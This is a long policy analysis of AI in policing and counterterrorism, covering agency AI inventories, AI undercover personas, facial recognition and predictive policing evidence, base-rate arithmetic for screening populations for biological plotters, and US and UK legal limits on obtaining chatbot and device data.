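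Similar systems already operate in the United States. ICE's ELITE tool extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help immigration officers build leads, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. DHS exempted it from the stricter rules for high-impact AI because it produces only tidied-up addresses. That reasoning is weak, because an officer who gets the wrong address may go to the wrong family's home. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, argues that DHS's inventory understates what ELITE does and that promised human checks tend to lapse. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active DHS systems with this type of exemption.

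Official inventories show how common these systems are but don't measure how well they work. DHS listed 238 uses of AI for 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The FBI listed 50 in January 2026 and had approved 139 by August, though approval does not mean a system is in use. In January, the FBI had not completed the required risk checks for any of its nine high-impact systems in operation, and the Justice Department missed the April deadline for completing them.

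Even less is public about intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, concludes that agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The group had to infer this mainly from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 confirmed in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. This is good evidence that agencies use AI, but there are no public figures on errors or on plots stopped.

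### Public forums and undercover personas

Software can scan far more online posts than officers can read, but it finds only people who post. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes tools that researchers linked to Chinese law enforcement built to classify illegal material on hidden sites. These are research tools, and it is unclear how many offenders they have helped catch.

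Some American police forces have paid for AI personas that talk to suspects. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes Overwatch, a product that the company Massive Blue markets for use against traffickers and also "college protesters". One county's package covered up to 50 personas and 24-hour monitoring of websites, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*. By the summer of 2024 it had led to no known arrests. The company refuses to give details, saying they could endanger investigations.

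Other police forces use AI only to change how an officer appears. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out* (Cole, October 2026) reports that Michigan police arrested a man who had allegedly arranged to meet a 15-year-old boy. The boy did not exist, and an officer had made his picture with AI but wrote the messages herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). Police in Connecticut also use AI to make undercover officers look like minors, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026).

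Using AI to help an undercover officer write messages seems much safer than letting a bot run the conversation. An officer can explain in court why she wrote each message, and she can stop when a suspect seems confused or unwell. A bot can hold hundreds of conversations at once, so if it pushed people towards crime, it would do so many times before anybody read the transcripts. AI might help one officer pose as several poison sellers at once in investigations of biological plots.

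Governments can also use covert personas for repression. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to keep notes on a campaign against dissidents abroad. The campaign involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. Some operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials.

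### Can software propose the right suspect?

Facial recognition works best when police already know whom they want. The Metropolitan Police says live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, have helped it arrest more than 2,000 people since the start of 2024. The method can help police find a known plotter, but not work out who is plotting.

Independent tests show that facial recognition software can make more errors for some racial groups than for others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search their national database for a face, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one of the lower settings, when the person was not in the database, the software proposed a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

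Predictive policing tries to do something harder, which is to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. The results have been mixed at best:

- In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND ran a randomised trial in 2012 in which some districts used forecasts of property crime. Crime did not fall measurably more in those districts, though the trial was small and commanders did not follow the plan consistently.
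- In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and that patrols based on it reduced crime by 7.4%. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the software.
- In Plainfield, New Jersey, the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from the same company's software with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than one in 200 matched.
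- In Chicago, police made a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that those on it were no less likely to become victims of shootings than similar people, but were more likely to be arrested for one.

The Chicago officers had received little guidance on what to do with the list, so some may have used it simply to find suspects after a shooting. In 2019, Los Angeles ended a separate programme that scored individuals, after its police inspector general found that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently.

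All these systems dealt with common crimes, with thousands of past cases to learn from. There have been very few attempts at biological mass murder, and the people behind them had little in common. A system that forecasts burglaries poorly is a poor basis for one that identifies future mass killers, and the police would have no practical way to check predictions about mass killers.

### Do officers check what AI tells them?

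Agencies usually respond to worries about errors by promising that a person will check the output. The check works only if that person is willing and able to disagree with the output. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, could turn an officer's hunch into an apparent match.

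Even trained specialists are prone to this. In 2012 Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners lists of possible matches from a computer search, after changing the order of some lists. The examiners were doing ordinary casework and did not know they were in a study. They were more likely to miss the true match when it was far down the list, and the prints they wrongly matched were more often near the top.

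The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people based on facial recognition matches, without any other evidence connecting them to the crime.

Language models can also make things up. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had invented a football match cited in one of his force's intelligence documents. The force had used the document to support a ban on visiting Israeli fans, and he had earlier told MPs that the force did not use AI. The match could have been checked in a minute, but a false statement about a private person's movements would be much harder to catch.

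Police could reduce these risks by linking every sentence of a summary to its source and requiring officers to open the source before they act. They could also plant known errors in the outputs to test how often officers notice them. Both measures take up some of the time that AI saves.

### Is cheaper reading enough?

The best argument for AI in policing is that it lets police read material that would otherwise cost too much to get through. RUSI's *Police.AI* argues that forces have more and more data and too few resources to analyse it. In the Bedfordshire case, human translation would have cost about 30p a message. At that price, a force can't translate the messages on every phone in every case, so it has to guess which phones matter. If the cost falls close to zero, the force can search every phone and pay a linguist to check the few passages that look important.

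Saving time could also help the police stop a plot. In the earlier example, they could act 29 days after a suspicious order, including 14 days to assess the supplier's report. If AI cut the assessment to two days, the police could act after 17 days, though legal steps and surveillance would still take as long as before. If the plotter needed 20 days after the order to finish, the police could then act three days before the plot was ready instead of nine days after.

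But AI also produces more leads, and people have to follow them up. If investigators can check 100 leads a week and new software increases the leads they receive from 80 to 400, they will leave 300 unchecked. The extra leads help only if the software ranks them well. This weakens Rowley's argument that politicians have put officer numbers ahead of technology. The union that represents his officers reacted angrily to that argument, according to Police Professional's *MPS and Federation clash over technology versus officer numbers* (2026).

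Offenders can use the same technology. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes criminals who used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent personas and pose as the FBI's online complaints centre. People who have encountered such impersonators may be slower to trust real FBI agents. AI also makes false tips easy to write, and if enough arrived, the FBI would need its ranking software just to find the genuine warnings its staff can find today.

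## Can screening large populations find a few plotters?

A system that searches a whole population for a few plotters will flag far more innocent people than plotters, even if it is extremely accurate, because plotters are so rare. Better software can only partly make up for this. Screening is more useful in small groups where plotters are less rare, such as the customers of a controlled service.

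Self-hosted models make screening everyone more attractive. If no company can read a plotter's prompts, the remaining signs of a plot may be in purchase, travel and phone records, mixed in with everyone else's. AI also makes it much cheaper to search such records in bulk.

### Why an accurate system mostly flags innocent people

The argument uses four quantities:

- Base rate (b): the share of the population who are plotters.
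- Sensitivity (t): the share of plotters whom the system flags.
- False-positive rate (f): the share of innocent people whom the system flags. Each of them is a false positive.
- Predictive value: the chance that someone the system has flagged is a plotter.

An officer deciding whether to investigate someone needs to know the predictive value. As a share of the whole population, flagged plotters make up b × t and flagged innocent people make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the flagged plotters by everyone flagged gives Bayes' rule:

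predictive value = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose there are 100 plotters among 100 million people, and a system catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people (0.001 × 99,999,900). The predictive value, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is 99 / (99 + 100,000), or about 0.1%. That is roughly one plotter for every 1,000 people flagged.

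A person the system flags is 99.9% likely to be innocent, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. Someone who hears only that error rate might conclude that a flagged person is 99.9% likely to be guilty. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy, and it could do a lot of damage if someone made it in a police briefing.

Raising the sensitivity hardly helps. A system that caught every plotter would find one more of them and still produce 100,000 false alarms. For a flagged person to have even odds of being a plotter, the system could flag only 99 innocent people out of 100 million, a false-positive rate of about one in a million. In general, even odds require a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate.

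For biological attacks, 100 plotters in 100 million people is probably far too high an estimate. Righetti's estimates imply about five attempts a year, even with AI, among roughly 220 million people who have the means, or one in 44 million. At that base rate, the same system would flag about 44,500 people for every plotter.

### Would a second test help?

Investigators could run a second test on everyone the system flags. Suppose this test flags 90% of plotters and 0.9% of innocent people, which makes it 100 times more likely to flag a plotter than an innocent person. In the case with 100 plotters, it would leave 89 plotters and 900 innocent people, and the chance that a given flagged person was a plotter would rise from 0.1% to about 9%.

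The odds that a flagged person is a plotter start at about 1 to 1,010, and the second test multiplies them by 100. A third test of the same strength would multiply them by 100 again, bringing the chance to about 91%. But the second and third tests would each miss a tenth of the remaining plotters, so 80 of the original 100 would still be flagged, along with eight innocent people.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by one test is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the next. Tests that draw on the same data usually aren't independent. If the original system searches card records for purchases of laboratory equipment, and the second test searches the same records for laboratory chemicals, the founder of a small biology company will trigger both for the same innocent reason.

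If the second test flagged half of the innocent people already flagged, it would leave 89 plotters among about 50,000 people. The chance that any one of them was a plotter would be less than 0.2%, only slightly higher than before.

Evidence is stronger when it comes from separate sources. For example, a relative who calls the police about someone's threats probably doesn't know that a supplier has also reported an odd order from him. The two reports are still not fully independent, because an eccentric amateur chemist may both place strange orders and worry his family.

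### Screening a smaller group

The base rate rises if the authorities screen only people who have done something that a plot requires, such as buying a controlled service. The table compares the whole population with a hypothetical group of 100,000 customers. It assumes that sensitivity is 99% throughout and that all five plotters are customers.

| Group | People | Plotters | False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
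|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, original case | 100 million | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole population, fewer plotters | 100 million | 5 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| Customers of a controlled service | 100,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 4.7% |
| The same customers, less accurate test | 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 2,000 | 0.25% |

If either group contains five plotters, screening the customers instead of the whole population raises the chance that a flagged person is a plotter from one in 20,000 to about one in 21. The system flags about 105 customers, few enough for a small team to look into all of them.

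The table's last row is probably more realistic. Nearly all customers for synthetic DNA work in biology, so a test has to distinguish dangerous biologists from harmless ones, which is harder than distinguishing biologists from the general public. Screening customers also misses plotters who get what they need elsewhere. If two of the five did so, the system could catch at most three.

A low predictive value matters less when alarms are few and quick to check. Suppose American screening software sent the FBI 2,000 flagged DNA orders a year, and a plotter placed one of them every five years. The FBI would examine 10,000 orders for each plotter, but only about 40 a week. Each order would come with a name, a delivery address and a stated purpose, and a phone call to the customer's institution might settle many of them.

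People who download open-weight models are a much worse group to screen. If 3 million people downloaded a popular model in a month and five of them were plotters, one in every 600,000 downloaders would be a plotter.

### Data mining for terrorists

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials considered searching large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued that this would fail. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in data analysis, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

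They distinguished searches that follow a known suspect's links to other people from searches that look through everyone's data for a suspicious pattern. They supported following links but objected to pattern searches, which they called predictive data mining.

Retailers use pattern searches to decide who should get advertising. According to Jonas and Harper, more than 90% of the people retailers pick don't respond, but each mistake wastes about a dollar and a moment of someone's time. A mistake in a terrorism investigation wastes days of work and can upend an innocent person's life.

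Retailers and banks also have far more past cases to learn from. A bank sees thousands of known card frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks occurred once or twice every few years and differed in their planning. Without a reliable pattern, a system might look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper objected that everyone is unusual in some way, and that terrorists could evade such a search by behaving normally.

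One of their examples is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made soon after the September 11 attacks. He searched for people in the United States with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and named 1,200 as the biggest threats. Five of the 19 hijackers were on the list.

One hijacker in every 240 names is a much better result than one plotter in 1,000, though Jonas and Harper treat the list as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. Forty investigators, each spending two days per name, could have checked the whole list in 12 weeks. Jonas and Harper's stronger objection is that Asher made the list after the authorities knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, so his success shows very little about whether he could have found them beforehand or could find a different type of attacker. The list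 also missed 14 of the hijackers and cast suspicion on people partly because of their religion.

Jonas and Harper thought ordinary investigation could have done better. The CIA knew that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, so finding these two could have led the FBI to others. But the FBI learned of them late and gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent as a routine task with a 30-day deadline.

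A lone attacker who runs a model at home has no such links to follow, so investigators would need a report from a supplier or relative to identify a suspect.

After a two-year study, an expert committee of the National Research Council similarly found data mining useful for detecting consumer fraud but less so against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate an attack (*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, 2008). The committee called the automatic identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable", according to The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog about search technology. It also found no scientific consensus that systems for detecting hostile intent from people's behaviour or bodies were ready for use.

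The committee accepted that detecting attacks in advance should be a high priority. Its judgement long predates modern AI, so its claims about what software can do need fresh testing. But better software has not changed the base rate of plotters or produced the missing examples of real attacks.

### Why did phone records and Section 702 give different results?

The largest known American test of bulk data against terrorism produced little benefit. Under a provision known as Section 215, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls and kept them for five years. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete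 difference to the outcome of an investigation.

The board examined 12 cases that the intelligence agencies had put forward as successes, some of which fell into more than one category:

- In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, but almost always repeated what the FBI had found in other ways.
- In five, they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection with the United States.
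- In four, they gave the FBI leads quickly in an urgent investigation, but did not help to stop an attack.
- In one, they arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation and was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

The records had not directly helped to discover or stop a plot in any of the cases. The agencies had chosen these cases to show the programme's value, so they probably did not leave out much stronger ones. A review group appointed by President Obama also concluded that the records were "not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute.

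Supporters of the programme argued that it could have exposed al-Mihdhar, who made calls from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen in 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was calling from. The board replied that the agency already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies who in the United States was in contact with that number, without collecting everyone's records.

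Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of the plot against the New York subway, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day in 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. It also acknowledged that a tool can be useful without providing the decisive clue in any one case. Two of its five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme.

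These findings only partly support the base-rate argument, because NSA analysts had to start from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, rather than search the records for suspicious patterns. They could then look at that number's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. If every number had 100 contacts of its own, three steps would reach about a million numbers (100³), most of them belonging to people with no connection to terrorism. But according to the board, the programme's main weakness was that the FBI could usually get the same information with narrower requests.

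The board was more positive about Section 702, the law that authorizes surveillance of selected foreigners. This surveillance helped expose Zazi's plot against the subway, and in 2014 the board credited it with providing the first clue in about 30 cases. In 2023 all five members agreed that it was valuable, although two did not sign that year's report, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The difference probably has two causes. Under Section 702, analysts choose foreign targets they expect to have useful information, so plotters are much more common among the people in contact with those targets than in the general population. The surveillance also captures what people write or say. A call record would have shown at most that Zazi had contacted a certain number, while his email showed that he urgently wanted advice on explosives.

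The evidence for Section 702 comes largely from the agencies that use it, and much of it is secret, so outsiders have to trust the board's reading. The evidence also does not show that mass screening works, because Section 702 surveillance starts with someone the NSA already has a reason to watch. It would miss a plotter who never contacts such a person.

### Could AI make false alarms cheaper?

Kim Taipale (2007), a specialist in technology and security law, answered Jonas and Harper at a Senate hearing, arguing that counterterrorism needs predictive tools. Taipale thought that measures such as tamper-proof records of who searched for what would let existing forms of oversight work for these tools too.

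In *Information Awareness* (2003), the computer scientists David Jensen, Matthew Rattigan and Hannah Blau argued that critics assumed too crude a system. Their simulated system ranked people instead of simply flagging them, used the links between people, and collected more data only on those who scored highly. These features could make a search considerably more accurate and expose fewer people's records. But the gain depended on certain conditions, and someone acting alone has few links for such a system to use.

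AI can reduce the time it takes to check the people a system flags. If an investigator spent two days on each of the 100,000 false alarms in the original example, checking them all in a year would take about 900 people. If AI prepared a file on each person that an investigator could review in ten minutes, about ten people could do it in a year.

But AI can clear someone only by examining more information about them, so the saving would come from opening the private records of 100,000 innocent people. The AI will also miss some plotters. If it wrongly cleared 10% of them, police files would describe about ten plotters as harmless, and an officer who later received a tip about one of them might take it less seriously.

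This reply is much stronger when the group being screened is small. An AI could save specialists weeks of work by summarising a few thousand flagged DNA orders, using information customers had already given the supplier. If the software wrongly cleared an order, a specialist could find the mistake by rechecking a random sample of cleared orders.

### Could AI learn without many real cases?

Modern AI might need fewer examples of real attacks than older systems did, because a language model has already learned a lot about biology and about how people plan projects. Developers could also create artificial examples or ask experts to act out harmless versions of a plot. The system could then look for the steps an attack requires, without needing a profile of likely attackers.

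This approach is most promising where those steps are hard to avoid. A plotter can easily change how he travels or what he posts online, but he still has to get materials. But legitimate scientists take many of the same steps. Even Anthropic's investigators, who could read what users typed, could not always tell plotters from scientists, and a system with only purchase records would have much less information.

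Artificial examples also reflect what their designers expect a plotter to do, so a system could do very well on them and still miss a real plotter who behaves differently. Developers would have trouble discovering this, because measuring sensitivity, like training, requires real cases.

Suppose a system flagged all ten known plotters in a test. By the usual 95% standard, its true sensitivity (the share of plotters it flags) could still be as low as 74%, because a system with 74% sensitivity would have a 5% chance of flagging all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that sensitivity was at least 99%, developers would have to test the system on about 300 known plotters without a miss. But Righetti found only about two relevant cases in 30 years among people with science degrees.

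The false-positive rate is easier to measure than the miss rate because developers can test a system on large numbers of innocent people. If it flagged nobody in a random sample of 3 million, they could be fairly confident that its false-positive rate was below one in a million. They might still have little idea how many plotters it would miss.

Sensitivity may also fall once plotters know that such a system exists. If it fell from 99% to 50% in the original example, the system would catch about half as many plotters but produce just as many false alarms. The plotters who changed their behaviour would probably be the more careful and capable ones, so the system could miss more than half of the potential harm. Keeping the method secret would slow this decline, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the system worked.

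### Ranking leads without naming suspects

AI could also rank tips so that investigators read the most worrying ones sooner, without declaring anyone a suspect. Suppose the police receive 10,000 tips, ten of which are serious, and software places eight of those ten in its top 1,000. An officer who starts with the top 1,000 would find one serious tip in every 125, compared with one in 1,000 when reading at random. The other two would wait longer, and someone would still have to read the remaining 9,000 tips to find them.

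This works because someone has already noticed something about each person being ranked. Ranking a whole population is far harder. If a population of 100 million included 100 plotters, the software would have to rank 50 of them above 99.999% of innocent people to get those 50 into the top 1,000 names. Even then, 95% of the people on that list would be innocent.

Investigators can reduce the harm by ranking orders or events with the names hidden, and revealing a name only when a person has decided that the facts justify it. The police would then never learn the names of most innocent customers. But the proportion of innocent people among those they did identify would be the same as before.

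### Harm to people wrongly flagged

For most people, a false alarm might mean that an analyst opens a file and closes it again, but for some it could mean questions to an employer, a search of their home or armed officers at the door. Harper (2007) told the Senate that predictive data mining would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". A false alarm can also last for years if one agency clears the person but another keeps the original flag. Prosecutors never charged Hatfill over the anthrax letters, but he waited six years for his settlement.

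False alarms also build up if the authorities repeat the search. A system that wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of people each year would flag about a million of the 100 million over ten years. If it relied on lasting traits such as occupation, it might flag the same 100,000 people every time, and they could remain under suspicion as long as they kept their jobs.

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while everyone else's is just under 0.06%. The overall rate is 0.1%, but the minority accounts for half of the false alarms. People in a group that police repeatedly investigate without cause may become less willing to report a threat.

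Collecting the data can also affect people whom the system never flags. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected the bulk collection of phone records to discourage lawful contact between journalists and sources, or between campaign groups and their members. Call records can reveal a call to a suicide hotline or an HIV clinic, even though they don't include what was said. The board saw no sign that the NSA was using the records to harass or blackmail anyone, but thought the government's past abuses made the risk more than theoretical.

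Many people might accept these harms if screening reliably prevented epidemics. If the system in the original example screened Righetti's 220 million people with the means to attempt an attack, it would flag about 220,000 innocent people a year and catch nearly all of the five who tried. Spending two days checking each flag would take about 2,000 investigators. GovAI estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year in that scenario, so the cost of screening would not by itself rule it out.

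But the 99% sensitivity was assumed for the calculation, and no published system has come close to showing it for people who plan mass killings alone. With a sensitivity of 10%, the same 2,000 investigators would find one plotter every two years on average, probably one of the less careful ones. They would also have no time to follow up tips from suppliers, relatives and the public, which have exposed far more plots than bulk data has.

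## What limits do law and civil liberties set?

Once police have good evidence against someone, American and British law generally lets them obtain that person's conversations with an AI model, whether a company holds the records or the person does. The law is stricter, and much less settled, when police want to search many people's data to find a suspect. Downloading or altering an open-weight model is rarely a crime in itself, so prosecutors usually need evidence of what the person meant to do with it.

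### Demanding data from American companies

The main limit in the United States is the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant must rest on probable cause and describe exactly what officers will search, according to Bomboy's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (2026). Probable cause means roughly a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime. Judges can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but they often let prosecutors use it if the officers relied on a warrant in good faith.

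For decades this protection mostly ended once someone gave information to a company. In United States v. Miller (1976) and Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they share both voluntarily. Applied strictly, this "third-party doctrine" would let police obtain a user's prompts from an AI company without a warrant.

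The Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone-location records in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts a suspect's phone had used. The majority held that obtaining them was a search, because such records reveal a person's movements in detail and phones create them automatically.

In June 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to a reverse search, in which police start with a place or a phrase and ask a company who was at the place or typed the phrase. A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location data for phones near the building. They could then follow some of those phones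 for two hours, even outside the original area, and finally learn the names of a few users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes.

In Chatrie v. United States, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data from Google, by a vote of 6–3 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The case involved a few hours of records, whereas the Court's earlier Carpenter decision concerned days or months, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone, even if they have opted in to Google's location history.

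The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left lower courts to consider whether police had probable cause and whether the warrant was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Those questions are hard because nearly everyone near a robbery is innocent. In 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had ruled that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. The dispute now matters less in practice because Google has moved location history from its servers to users' phones.

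Keyword warrants, which ask who typed certain words into a search engine, are closer to the problem of AI misuse. State supreme courts have treated them differently:

- In People v. Seymour (2023), Colorado's court considered a warrant for everyone who had searched for the address of a Denver house before arsonists killed five people there. It found that the state constitution protects search histories, but let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith.
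- In Commonwealth v. Kurtz (2025), police had asked Google who searched for a rape victim's name or address before the attack. A plurality of Pennsylvania's court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches.

The Pennsylvania opinion came before Chatrie and looks weaker now, since typing a search is an ordinary use of a phone. The digital-rights group EFF expects courts to apply Chatrie beyond location data. Chatbot conversations would be an obvious candidate, because they can reveal more about a person than a list of searches does.

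Companies that host chatbots already receive demands for user data. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. The administrator of a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators asked OpenAI who had written them. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before it hands over conversations. It is less certain that the Constitution requires one, because no Supreme Court ruling deals with chatbot logs.

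Users also cannot assume that such conversations are legally confidential. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged as conversations with a lawyer would be. The ruling covered what prosecutors may read and did not decide whether they need a warrant to obtain it.

A reverse search for prompts about a toxin would run into the base-rate problem. In the earlier example of a controlled service, about one flagged customer in 21 was a plotter. American courts refuse to define probable cause as a percentage, but a chance of about 5% would probably not justify searching each flagged customer's home. Police could make discreet inquiries first, then seek warrants for the few people whose conduct still looked suspicious.

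### Buying data instead

American agencies can avoid some of these rules by buying data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps, websites and public records. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys this data. More than 25 civil-society groups asked Congress in November to close what they call the data broker loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

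Police can arrest people and advertisers cannot, and people who let a weather app see their location seldom expect police to receive it. These differences weaken officials' argument that police should be able to buy what any company can buy. Chatrie leaves open whether police need a warrant to buy location data, because police in that case compelled Google to hand it over. Internal rules have been a weak substitute for a warrant. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2023 that three of the department's agencies had used purchased location data without following its privacy requirements.

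### British powers over inference providers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the authorities several ways to obtain data from a company. With an interception warrant, they can read messages. A minister approves most of these warrants, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is an independent judge, must then approve the minister's decision. Police normally need an independent office's permission to obtain communications data, which covers who used a service, when and how, but not what they wrote.

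The act's broad definitions probably cover inference providers. A "communication" can pass between a person and a thing, which describes a prompt fairly well, and a telecommunications service can include one that helps people create or store communications. But no prominent court ruling has confirmed that this reading applies to AI models. George Balston argues in a RUSI commentary that Britain should clarify how its powers apply before criminal use of open-weight models becomes routine, so that police already have guidance, technical capability and working relationships with providers.

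Clearer definitions would still leave gaps. The government can order a telecommunications company to keep communications data for up to a year, but not the content of messages. If an inference provider has stored no prompts, police can intercept only what the user sends from then on. They also cannot normally use intercepted messages as evidence in a criminal trial, so they need another way to prove what a suspect asked the model.

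Many inference providers are outside Britain. An agreement in force since 2022 allows British authorities to send orders directly to American companies in serious cases, though not to target Americans. Britain has no such agreement with China, where several leading open models come from. A suspect who uses a Chinese provider may therefore be easier to investigate through his own computer.

### Searching a device

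Police have to examine a person's computer to see what that person has asked a model run at home. American officers normally need a warrant to search a home, and since Riley v. California (2014) they have also needed one to search an arrested person's phone. British police can use a search warrant, or they can get into a device secretly and remotely with an equipment-interference warrant. The latter requires a link to serious crime and, except in an emergency, a Judicial Commissioner's prior approval.

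The UK government's *Equipment interference code of practice* covers equipment including desktop computers, laptops, phones and storage drives. A warrant can authorise officers to obtain communications, data about the equipment and "other information". A prompt to a self-hosted model may not count as a communication if it never leaves the laptop, but officers could still copy a saved conversation or the model file as "other information".

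| What police want | Usual route in the United States | Usual route in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Account details held by a provider | Subpoena | Authorisation from an independent office |
| Stored prompts and answers | Warrant | Judge's production order or interception warrant |
| Prompts as the user sends them | Wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant | Interception warrant |
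| Files on a seized computer | Warrant | Search warrant or powers that follow an arrest |
| Files on a computer reached remotely | Warrant for remote access | Equipment-interference warrant |

Encryption can defeat any of these orders if officers cannot unlock the device. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a password can lead to up to two years in prison, or five in a national-security case. American courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, lets a suspect refuse.

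A warrant limits whose device officers may hack, but they may still collect letters to a doctor and photographs of friends along with the evidence. The 2025 edition of the *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* therefore includes safeguards for copying, storing, disclosing and destroying data after officers have seen it, and for handling legally privileged material.

### Screening everyone

American law allows some searches without individual suspicion, such as sobriety checkpoints and subway bag checks. In Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), the Supreme Court rejected roadblocks whose main purpose was to find ordinary crime, but added that a suitable roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A permanent search of everyone's purchases would be much harder to defend on this basis, because it would continue even when there was no particular threat.

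The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic can scan their users' prompts and report what they find. If Congress forced inference providers to scan, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to look for it, which avoids much of this difficulty. A mandatory filter that only blocked requests would probably raise fewer problems than one that sent users' names to the police.

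Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act falls between targeted surveillance and mass collection. It requires American companies to provide the communications of selected foreigners without a warrant for each person. Intelligence agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. When those targets write to Americans, the messages go into the same databases, and the FBI can search those databases for a particular American without a warrant.

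Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continued because existing orders stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains. Those orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that companies might stop complying, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

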